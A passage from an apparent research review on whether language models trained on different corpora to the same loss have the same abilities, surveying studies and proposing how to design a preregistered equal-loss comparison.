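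The likely reason is that a RedPajama model learns to predict code directly, whereas a C4 model has to be large or well trained to predict code equally well. Matching the two by their loss on code therefore pairs a strong C4 model with a weaker RedPajama one. An advantage at equal loss on one evaluation text could come from this kind of mismatch, so the result is more convincing if it holds on several texts that resemble neither corpus.

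The same paper's best-known figure is that only 18 of 46 tasks (39%) scaled predictably. On those tasks, scores followed a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. On the rest, scores got worse as loss fell, changed direction, jumped suddenly, were too noisy, or showed no trend.

Loss-sufficiency can still hold for tasks that this tally counts as irregular, because it requires only that models with the same loss get the same score. A curve that bends or jumps can meet that requirement. Du and colleagues saw no progress on the exam tests until the loss fell to 2.2. This tally would count those tests as irregular, although models of all three sizes followed one curve. Noise is a different problem, since a score that varies at random can't be predicted from loss or anything else.

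Some of the irregularity came from how researchers set up the tests. Performance on CommonsenseQA changed direction in one group's results and scaled cleanly in another's, but the two groups used different numbers of answer choices. Performance on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, appeared to have no trend when the models covered only a narrow range of losses, but a trend emerged over a wider range.

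Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, combine the two findings. They accept that many abilities are hard to forecast, but argue from *LLMs on the Line* for the narrow reading of loss-sufficiency, that models trained on the same data to the same loss have the same abilities. They adopt this as a working assumption for comparing architectures, and say that research on data probably needs other methods.

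Some changes to the training data preserve the relationship between loss and accuracy. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) compares several strategies for expanding the training data, at several model sizes. Average accuracy on five tests followed a single curve against validation loss for all the strategies. Presumably these strategies changed the character of the text less than replacing C4 with The Pile would.

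### Moving the yardstick closer to the task

If loss on general text fails to predict task performance across corpora because most of that text has little to do with the task, loss on more relevant text should predict it better. *Capability Salience Vector* (2025) keeps the existing text but gives more weight to the tokens that matter for a particular ability. In *SuperValid*, Sun, Tian and colleagues (2026) wrote new text instead.

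Sixteen benchmarks were grouped into six abilities, such as basic mathematics, code generation and general knowledge. A language model extracted the concepts and kinds of reasoning that each benchmark question requires. A search tool found passages about them in a web corpus, and a second language model discarded the irrelevant ones. The first model then rewrote the remaining passages as explanations, new questions and worked solutions. This produced about 86,000 texts that cover the same knowledge as the benchmarks without copying their format.

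They related a model's loss L on these texts to its average score on the corresponding benchmarks with an S-shaped curve:

score = γ + (1 − γ) / (1 + e^(α(L − β)))

γ is the score from guessing, β is the loss at which a model is halfway between guessing and a perfect score, and α sets the steepness. One curve per ability fitted public models from several developers. For general knowledge, the typical error was about 2.6 percentage points. When the researchers used the retrieved passages without rewriting them, it rose to 4.8 points, and when they used the benchmark questions with the right answers filled in, it was 8.5. The loss on a question's full text includes its wording and format, which may be why the benchmarks themselves made the worst yardstick.

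The more direct test of the dispute compared three models with different architectures and data mixtures. Their benchmark scores did not follow a common curve when plotted against ordinary validation loss, even after token weighting, but did when plotted against loss on the new texts. Sun and colleagues also trained one model on 2 trillion tokens and increased the share of synthetic text halfway through. After the switch, the earlier curve relating ordinary loss to benchmark scores no longer described the model, while the relationship between scores and loss on the new texts stayed the same.

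These results support loss-sufficiency, but in a weaker form than its defenders need. The loss is measured on texts from the same benchmarks that provide the scores, so someone has to know which tasks matter before measuring it. Sun and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that they measured loss per token with each model's own tokeniser, which makes comparisons between model families less exact.

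The training corpus greatly affects the relationship between loss and ability when loss is measured on general text. It matters less when loss is measured on text about the same subject as the task, and very little when loss is measured on the right answers, since that loss is almost by definition a measure of ability. A natural interpretation is that the corpus affects ability mainly by changing how well a model predicts text relevant to the task. Loss on general text averages those changes with everything else the model has learned.

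### Why equal loss can still hide differences

*LLMs on the Line* suggests that models with the same corpus and loss are nearly interchangeable. But Liu and colleagues found models of equal loss that differed in their accuracy on new tasks, and Wen and colleagues found checkpoints of one model that behaved in opposite ways. The studies differed in the stage of training they covered, how they tested models and the kinds of behaviour they examined.

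Distance from the entropy floor is part of the explanation. With the constants that Besiroglu and colleagues re-estimated, the scaling law puts a model with 420 million parameters and 8.4 billion training tokens about 1 nat above the floor, so it still has a great deal to learn. If the corpus fixes the order in which models learn its features, as in the theory of Huang and colleagues, then loss measures how far a model has got through that order, and a different corpus gives a different order. In the comparison where Liu and colleagues deliberately spoiled one model, both models were within about 0.01 nats of the floor, so further learning could barely lower the loss. With the same re-estimated constants, the scaling law puts OLMo 3 roughly 0.17 nats above the floor when its behaviour swung.

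This can't be the whole explanation, because Huang and colleagues found differences at equal loss on a rare task even among small models, some of them far above the floor.

Training models further before testing them also changes the comparison. Liu and colleagues mostly trained a classifier on top of each model, whereas Mayilvahanan and colleagues tested theirs directly. Weight decay, a penalty that keeps a model's weights small, hardly moved the curves in *LLMs on the Line*. But *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026), which studies how well models adapt to later training, reports that models differing only in weight decay sometimes had similar pretraining losses but unequal results on later tasks. In some cases, the model with the lower loss did worse.

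Fine-tuning can also hide a real difference between models. In *Evaluating Federated Pre-Training* (2026), models with clearly different losses got very similar scores after fine-tuning. When the researchers removed 99.9% of the fine-tuning examples, the correlation between pretraining loss and final score was 0.02, though this came from only five models. A fine-tuned score therefore reflects both how easily a model adapts and what it had already learned, so neither kind of test can replace the other.

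The training methods differed as well. Mayilvahanan and colleagues varied settings within the normal range and said that more unusual methods might move the curves. Chen and colleagues introduced one such method, an optimiser, in *Nexus*. *Beyond Perplexity* (2026) compares several methods that save memory by restricting how a model's weights can change. Across 90 checkpoints trained on C4, predictions from loss alone correlated at about 0.87 with scores on later tests. Adding eight measurements of the models' internal geometry raised the correlation to about 0.91. Loss predicted scores well even across these methods, but the method with the lowest loss did not always score best.

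Average scores can hide differences between models of equal loss. Two Mamba models, one trained on the Pile and the other on C4, differed by up to half a nat on individual tests, each doing better on some, but their average losses over the study's five listed tests were 4.70 and 4.75. The averages alone would suggest that equal yardstick loss had meant equal ability. Averaging is useful because it reduces noise. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) reports that accuracy on single tests varies considerably from one checkpoint to the next, especially in small models. But averaging also removes real differences that cancel out.

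Some differences never enter the average, rather than cancelling out within it. *Cracks in the Foundation* (2026) investigates seemingly minor changes to architecture and reports that training loss correlated only slightly with how well models handled long texts. *LLMs on the Line* tested models on short questions, and their context never exceeded 3,076 tokens, so its finding that architecture hardly matters may not extend to long documents.

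In the extreme case, the training data doesn't determine which rule a network learns. *Patterning* (2026) describes transformers that learn to judge whether strings of brackets are properly nested. The training data leaves out strings such as "))((", which have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but aren't properly nested. A network can therefore classify every training example correctly either by checking the nesting or by comparing the two counts. Some networks learn the nesting rule and others the counting rule, in proportions that depend on the architecture, regularisation and random starting weights. Testing on more strings from the same source can't reveal which rule a network has learned, because the two rules disagree only on the strings that the source leaves out.

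## How to design the equal-loss test

A decisive equal-loss test needs a target like the missing bracket strings, where different ways of fitting the training data lead to different answers. It also needs two corpora that differ in little but structure, models of several sizes trained on each, and a text for comparing their losses. Researchers have to make most of these choices before training, because they could find an explanation for almost any result afterwards.

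### Choosing the targets and the measure of match

Testing a single target is risky, because one corpus may produce better models on every target. In *Different Corpora, Different Skills?*, Vaira, Chavales and Nugues (2026) trained small models on equal numbers of words from either the 1911 *Encyclopaedia Britannica* or BabyLM 2026, a mixture that includes child-directed speech, dialogue and simple encyclopedia articles. The BabyLM models did better on the grammar test BLiMP in all 20 matched comparisons. The Britannica models did better in 18 of 20 on a test of keeping track of objects, for example as a story moves them between boxes.

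With two targets, researchers can predict a crossover, in which each corpus gives better results on the target it matches. Better general quality or a luckier learning rate would tend to help a model on both targets, so these are less likely to explain a crossover than a better result on one target.

The prediction has to come from a measure of how well each corpus matches the tasks, calculated from the corpora and tasks alone. Content frequency is the easiest to compute, but the two corpora should be designed to have equal word frequencies, so it is more useful here for checking that they do. Combination coverage works well when researchers can list the elements that the target combines. The percentage of combinations covered can mislead on its own, as the image grids and module libraries showed, so researchers should also record how many partners each element has and whether all the elements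 are connected.

Task diversity suits corpora that come from many separate generators. Guo, Peng and colleagues (2026) briefly trained models on sequences from untrained recurrent networks before training them on noisy web text (*Synthetic Pre-Pre-Training Improves Language Model Robustness to Noisy Pre-Training Data*). Sequences from one or ten networks helped little, but about a hundred networks were enough for a clear gain. The number of generators is easy to fix beforehand, but it does not show where the training tasks lie relative to the target.

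Measuring epiplexity, the amount of structure that a model with limited compute can extract from data, requires no list of elements or tasks. Finzi and colleagues compared two orderings of the same chess records, one with the moves first and the other with the resulting board first. Putting the board first gave higher epiplexity. After fine-tuning, models trained on that order were much better at judging which side was ahead, but no better at solving chess puzzles. A single value of epiplexity could not have predicted that one task would improve and the other would not.

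A test of relevance could supply the missing part. Researchers would train a small model on practice items from the target task twice, once from random weights and once after training on the corpus. Both times they would add up the excess of the loss over its final value:

R = Σ (ℓᵢ − ℓ_final), from random weights − Σ (ℓᵢ − ℓ_final), after the corpus

A corpus with a higher R has already taught the model more of what the target requires. Measuring R is close to running a small version of the experiment, so it avoids circularity only if the practice items stay out of the final test and the researchers register their prediction before training the larger models. The experiment then tests whether a ranking from tiny models holds at equal loss and greater size. Where the elements of a task are clear, coverage is simpler and less open to dispute.

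### Building the corpora

Ordinary corpora such as C4 and FineWeb-Edu differ in topic, vocabulary, style and quality, so a gap between models trained on them could have many causes. *From Parallels to Divergence* (2026) describes two established ways to build pairs of corpora with fewer differences, which are to alter the syntax of natural text or to generate text from an artificial grammar. An artificial grammar gives researchers direct control, but the text it generates rarely matches verbs with subjects and objects as real text does. The paper combines the two approaches by extracting meanings from natural text and expressing them through different grammars, so that the content stays the same while the form changes.

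*Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026) independently varied two properties of a corpus of simple stories. It either kept the word order intact or shuffled it within each sentence, and either kept the content words or swapped them for others of the same part of speech, drawn so that word frequencies did not change. Comparing the four versions separates the effect of word order from the effect of which words occur together. The study trained three seeds per version and saved five checkpoints of each, but it measured how closely the models' internal representations resemble brain activity, not how well the models generalise.

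Guo and colleagues built control sequences that matched their synthetic data's frequencies of single tokens, pairs or triples but lacked its longer patterns. These controls gave almost none of the synthetic data's benefit.

Corpora with equal word frequencies can still differ in how predictable they are. Suppose two corpora mention the same 1,000 people and the same 1,000 cities equally often, but each person appears with 50 different cities in corpus A and only 5 in corpus B. A then covers 5% of the possible pairs and B covers 0.5%. If each person's cities are equally likely, a model that has learned the pairs still has a loss of ln 50 = 3.91 nats in A and ln 5 = 1.61 nats in B when it predicts the city after the person's name. If cities make up 1% of the tokens, A's entropy floor is 0.023 nats per token higher than B's. A's wider coverage makes it a better match for unfamiliar pairs but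 also harder to predict, so the models' losses on their own text will differ even if both learn perfectly.

### Training the models and interpolating

Each corpus needs models of at least three or four sizes, with several random seeds for each size. Much of this grid already exists in DataDecide, a collection described in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026), which covers 25 corpora, with models of 4 to 90 million parameters and a one-billion-parameter target model for each. Its corpora are not matched pairs, so researchers would have to repeat the training on matched corpora. Training three seeds on each of two corpora, with one billion parameters and 20 billion tokens per run, would take only about 0.1% of Chinchilla's training compute, before any tuning.

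Two runs rarely stop at exactly the same loss, so researchers have to save checkpoints and interpolate. If the chosen loss L* lies between two checkpoints with losses L₁ and L₂ and scores s₁ and s₂, the estimated score at L* is

s* = s₁ + (s₂ − s₁) · (L₁ − L*) / (L₁ − L₂).

For example, if a model scores 41% at a loss of 3.04 nats and 47% at 2.98, its estimated score at 3.00 is 45%, and each 0.01 nats corresponds to one percentage point. For the smaller models that Guo and colleagues trained on clean text, the standard deviation of final loss between seeds was 0.001 to 0.002 nats, which would correspond to 0.1 to 0.2 points. It should be feasible to match the losses closely enough.

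Scores vary much more. Among the smallest models that Vaira and colleagues trained on 10 million words of text alone, without the help of larger models' predictions, the Britannica model led by 3.0 points on tracking objects with one seed and trailed by 6.5 with the other. Neighbouring checkpoints can differ even more, as they did in OLMo 3. A straight line through two such checkpoints would be meaningless, so researchers should fit a curve through several and report the spread around it. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* cites evidence that bits per byte is often a more reliable measure than accuracy. Recording both would show whether a gap appears under only one scoring rule.

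Another drawback of checkpoints from the middle of a run is that the learning rate has not yet come down. In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan and colleagues used them in place of shorter runs because training thousands of models separately was not feasible. Completing a few shorter runs with their full learning-rate schedules would show how much the higher learning rate matters.

### Equal loss on which text?

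The hardest choice is which text to match the losses on. If researchers use each model's own held-out text, they have to compare how far each loss is above its floor, the lowest achievable loss on that text. They can only estimate the floor for natural text, but they can calculate it for text from a known generator, such as the artificial grammar that Liu and colleagues used.

Even with an exact floor, loss on each model's own text isn't a fair measure, as the two-task mixture shows. As in Huang and colleagues' theorem, each model keeps the features with the highest utility, and its loss on a task is the total strength of the features it drops. In each task the strengths (1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on) add up to π²/6, or about 1.645. The answers contain no noise, so the floor is zero.

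- When the rare task makes up 8% of the data, a model of width 4 keeps three common features and one rare one. Its loss is 1.645 − (1 + 1/4 + 1/9) = 0.284 on the common task and 1.645 − 1 = 0.645 on the rare task. On its own mixture, the loss is 0.92 × 0.284 + 0.08 × 0.645 = 0.313.
- When the rare task makes up 30%, a model of width 5 keeps three common features and two rare ones. Its loss on the common task is again 0.284, but on the rare task it is 1.645 − (1 + 1/4) = 0.395. On its own mixture, the loss is 0.70 × 0.284 + 0.30 × 0.395 = 0.317.

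The table compares these two models on several texts and adds a model of width 4 trained on the 30% mixture.

| Text used to measure loss | 8%, width 4 | 30%, width 5 | 30%, width 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own mixture | 0.313 | 0.317 | 0.392 |
| Common task only | 0.284 | 0.284 | 0.284 |
| Both tasks equally | 0.464 | 0.339 | 0.464 |
| Rare task only | 0.645 | 0.395 | 0.645 |

The first two models have nearly the same loss on their own mixtures, yet the second is far better at the rare task. When both tasks count equally, however, the first model's loss is (0.284 + 0.645)/2 = 0.464 and the second's is (0.284 + 0.395)/2 = 0.339. Because these losses are unequal, comparing the two models doesn't test the match hypothesis.

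The last column shows how misleading it can be to measure each model's loss on its own training mixture. At width 4, both models learn the same four features, so they answer every question identically. Their losses differ, at 0.313 and 0.392, because the second mixture contains more of the task that both do badly.

Measuring both models on a shared text removes this illusion, but the result depends on what the text contains. The models in the first two columns have the same loss on the common task, but their losses differ by 0.25 on the rare one. If the rare task makes up a fraction w of the text, their overall losses differ by 0.25 · w. That is 0.125 when each task makes up half the text, but 0.0025 when the rare task makes up 1%, and researchers might well treat losses that close as equal.

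A real gap can also remain on a balanced text. With the 8% mixture, a model of width 11 has a loss of 0.250 when both tasks count equally. With the 30% mixture, a model of width 7 has almost the same loss, 0.253. But the wider model's loss on the rare task is 0.395, compared with 0.284 for the narrower one, and its lower loss on the common task offsets this. The broad reading of loss-sufficiency is therefore false in this theory. If researchers keep widening both models while holding their balanced losses equal, the difference between their rare-task losses shrinks towards zero, but the ratio settles at about 1.28. Whether the gap closes with scale depends on whether researchers report the difference or the ratio, so they have to choose that beforehand as well.

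Results on real text also depend on which validation set is used to measure loss. Lourie and colleagues found that models trained on C4 and on RedPajama followed a single curve on HellaSwag when loss was measured on C4, as loss-sufficiency predicts. When loss was measured on source code, the C4 models appeared much better at equal loss. *Breaking the Token Ceiling* (2026) compares models that take bytes or tokens as input. At a given compute budget, all five alternatives to an ordinary token model beat it on one validation set, but only one did on another.

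*AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes how Yandex's developers ran into the problem while choosing training settings for a large model. When they ranked models by loss on held-out training documents, agreement with a ranking by benchmark scores was only 42%. Measuring loss on other sets of web pages, code and benchmark data raised agreement to between 87% and 94%. The highest figure, 94% for code, partly reflects selection, because the developers had picked the code sets for their agreement with programming benchmarks.

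This sensitivity also matters for developers who use loss to choose data. *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (Chen, Miao and colleagues, 2026) surveys methods for setting the proportions of different sources. Most of these methods look for the mixture that produces the model with the lowest loss on a held-out set. The survey identifies poor transfer from one validation set to another as one of the main problems.

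Text close to the target has the opposite defect, because matching models on it can remove the effect researchers want to study. If two models are matched on the rare task itself, the gap on that task disappears by definition. Matching them on text about the same subject, such as the passages that Sun and colleagues wrote, can also remove much of the effect. Such text is more useful in a second analysis. If a gap at equal general loss disappears once the models also have equal loss on relevant text, the structure of the data probably helped by making that text easier to predict. If the gap remains, something that neither loss captures must be responsible.

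The test should therefore measure both models' loss mainly on the same broad text, which neither model trained on, with the proportions of its parts fixed before training. Measuring loss on two or three other texts can show whether the result depends on the choice of text.

### Why the choice must come before the results

*On Data Scaling in Tabular ML* (Rubachev, Lazarev and Babenko, October 2026) shows how much results can differ between two reasonable validation sets. In tabular problems, a model predicts one column of a table from the others. For example, it might use a flight's route, airline and date to predict whether the flight will leave late. The study uses eight datasets with up to about ten million training examples. Each has an ordinary test set, drawn from the same source as the training data, and a shifted one, usually from a later period. For flights, the training data ended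 in 2022 and the shifted test set came from 2024.

They then trained 95,700 simple neural networks with roughly 10,000 to 10 million parameters. For each width and dataset size, they tried 100 combinations of learning rate and weight decay. They selected the best network from these runs twice, once using ordinary validation data and once using shifted validation data.

Larger networks did better on the ordinary tests for almost every dataset, and their advantage grew with the amount of data. On the shifted tests, more data also helped, but more parameters brought little or no consistent benefit, and about 100,000 parameters were enough on most datasets. A researcher could therefore have argued for or against larger networks by choosing the validation set after the runs were finished.

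The disagreement also affected which networks looked best. With small training sets, the choice of validation data that Rubachev and colleagues used to tune the networks and decide when to stop training made little difference. With about a million examples or more, tuning on ordinary data sometimes produced networks that kept improving on the ordinary test while getting worse on the shifted one. This was clearest for predicting weather, flight delays and cooking times.

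The researchers studied networks other than language models, and used validation data to select them rather than to match them at equal loss. But the same danger applies to a grid of language models, because researchers can also choose the measure after seeing the scores.

### What each result would mean

Researchers also need to decide how small a difference in loss counts as equal. *Anything Goes?* (2025) found that models trained on noun phrases in orders that human languages use had no significant advantage in perplexity over models trained on orders that human languages don't use. The second group nevertheless did worse on a test of generalisation. The lack of a significant difference in perplexity doesn't show that the losses were equal, so the models' unequal ability may still reflect unequal loss. Showing that the difference lies within a margin set beforehand would be more convincing.

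The table gives the main possible results at equal loss on the shared text. "Matched" and "unmatched" refer to the measure fixed before training.

| Result on the target task | What it would favour |
|---|---|
| Scores are equal for both corpora at every size | Loss-sufficiency, on the broad reading |
| The matched corpus leads at every size, and unmatched models still fail at losses far below the point where matched ones first succeeded | The strong form of the match hypothesis |
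| The matched corpus leads at small sizes, but the gap closes as models grow | An interaction, in which scale makes up for poor structure |
| The matched corpus leads only above a certain size | An interaction, in which models need enough capacity to use the structure |
| The corpora score equally at each size, but larger models beat smaller ones at the same loss | A separate benefit of size |
| Each corpus leads on the target it matches | The match hypothesis, with general data quality an unlikely explanation |
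| The unmatched corpus leads | Neither claim, since loss is not sufficient and this measure of match is wrong |

Several of these results could occur together. For example, the test could show both a lead for the matched corpus and a separate benefit of size. The benefit of size would also count against the narrow reading of loss-sufficiency, because the models being compared share a corpus. Equal scores support loss-sufficiency only if the models succeed on some items and fail on others. If the models all score 0% or all score 100%, the test cannot detect a gap.

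### Other differences that could produce a gap

Training a separate tokeniser for each corpus is an easy mistake to make. Vaira and colleagues did this and got 1.95 tokens per word for BabyLM and 1.42 for Britannica, so equal numbers of words meant 37% more tokens for BabyLM. They repeated part of the experiment with the BabyLM models limited to as many training steps as their Britannica counterparts, and the contrast remained. A single tokeniser trained on both corpora would avoid the problem.

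Tuning can unintentionally favour one corpus. Yandex trained four versions of a model on 2 trillion tokens each, improving one component at a time. New data raised the average score by 3.9 points, and better hyperparameters, the last change, added 0.5. A half-point gap between two corpora could therefore come from settings that suit one of them better. Each corpus should get the same number of tuning runs, with settings chosen by loss on the shared text and never by the target score. Even this leaves some room for error, as *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* showed.

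Contamination can distort the loss measurement as well as the results on the target tasks. If one corpus contains copies of the shared text used to measure loss, its model's loss will look too low, and researchers will pair that model with a stronger one from the other corpus. They can search both corpora for copies of the shared text and the target tasks, or use invented tasks like those that Huang and colleagues added to OLMo's training data.

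Unequal compute is harder to remove. Models may need longer training to reach the chosen loss on one corpus than on the other, and Liu and colleagues found that longer training can improve transfer even when the loss stays the same. Equalising compute would usually make the losses unequal again. Instead, researchers can measure how much scores vary among models trained on one corpus to the same loss, but with different sizes and training lengths. A difference in scores between corpora is meaningful only if it is clearly larger than that variation.

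### The parts that already exist

*LLMs on the Line* comes closest to the comparison at equal loss. It includes two 417-million-parameter Llama models, one trained on FineWeb-Edu and the other on C4, that both average 3.58 nats of loss over five validation corpora. On five tests, the FineWeb-Edu model's average loss is 4.04 and the C4 model's is 4.78. Most of that difference comes from MMLU, where results were erratic, and without it the averages are 4.49 and 4.65. Each model's own training corpus is among the five validation corpora. The study had many checkpoints and a shared measure of loss, but its corpora differ in content as well as structure, and it had no measure of match.

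Other studies supply what it lacks. The rebuilt story corpora separate word order from word choice. Vaira and colleagues found opposite results on two targets, using equal word budgets and two seeds, but did not match the models' losses. The OLMo runs of Huang and colleagues give the cleanest comparison of size and frequency at equal general loss, but they varied how much task data the models were trained on, not how the rest of the corpus was organised. None of these studies combined a comparison at equal loss with matched corpora, a prediction fixed in advance and several model sizes.
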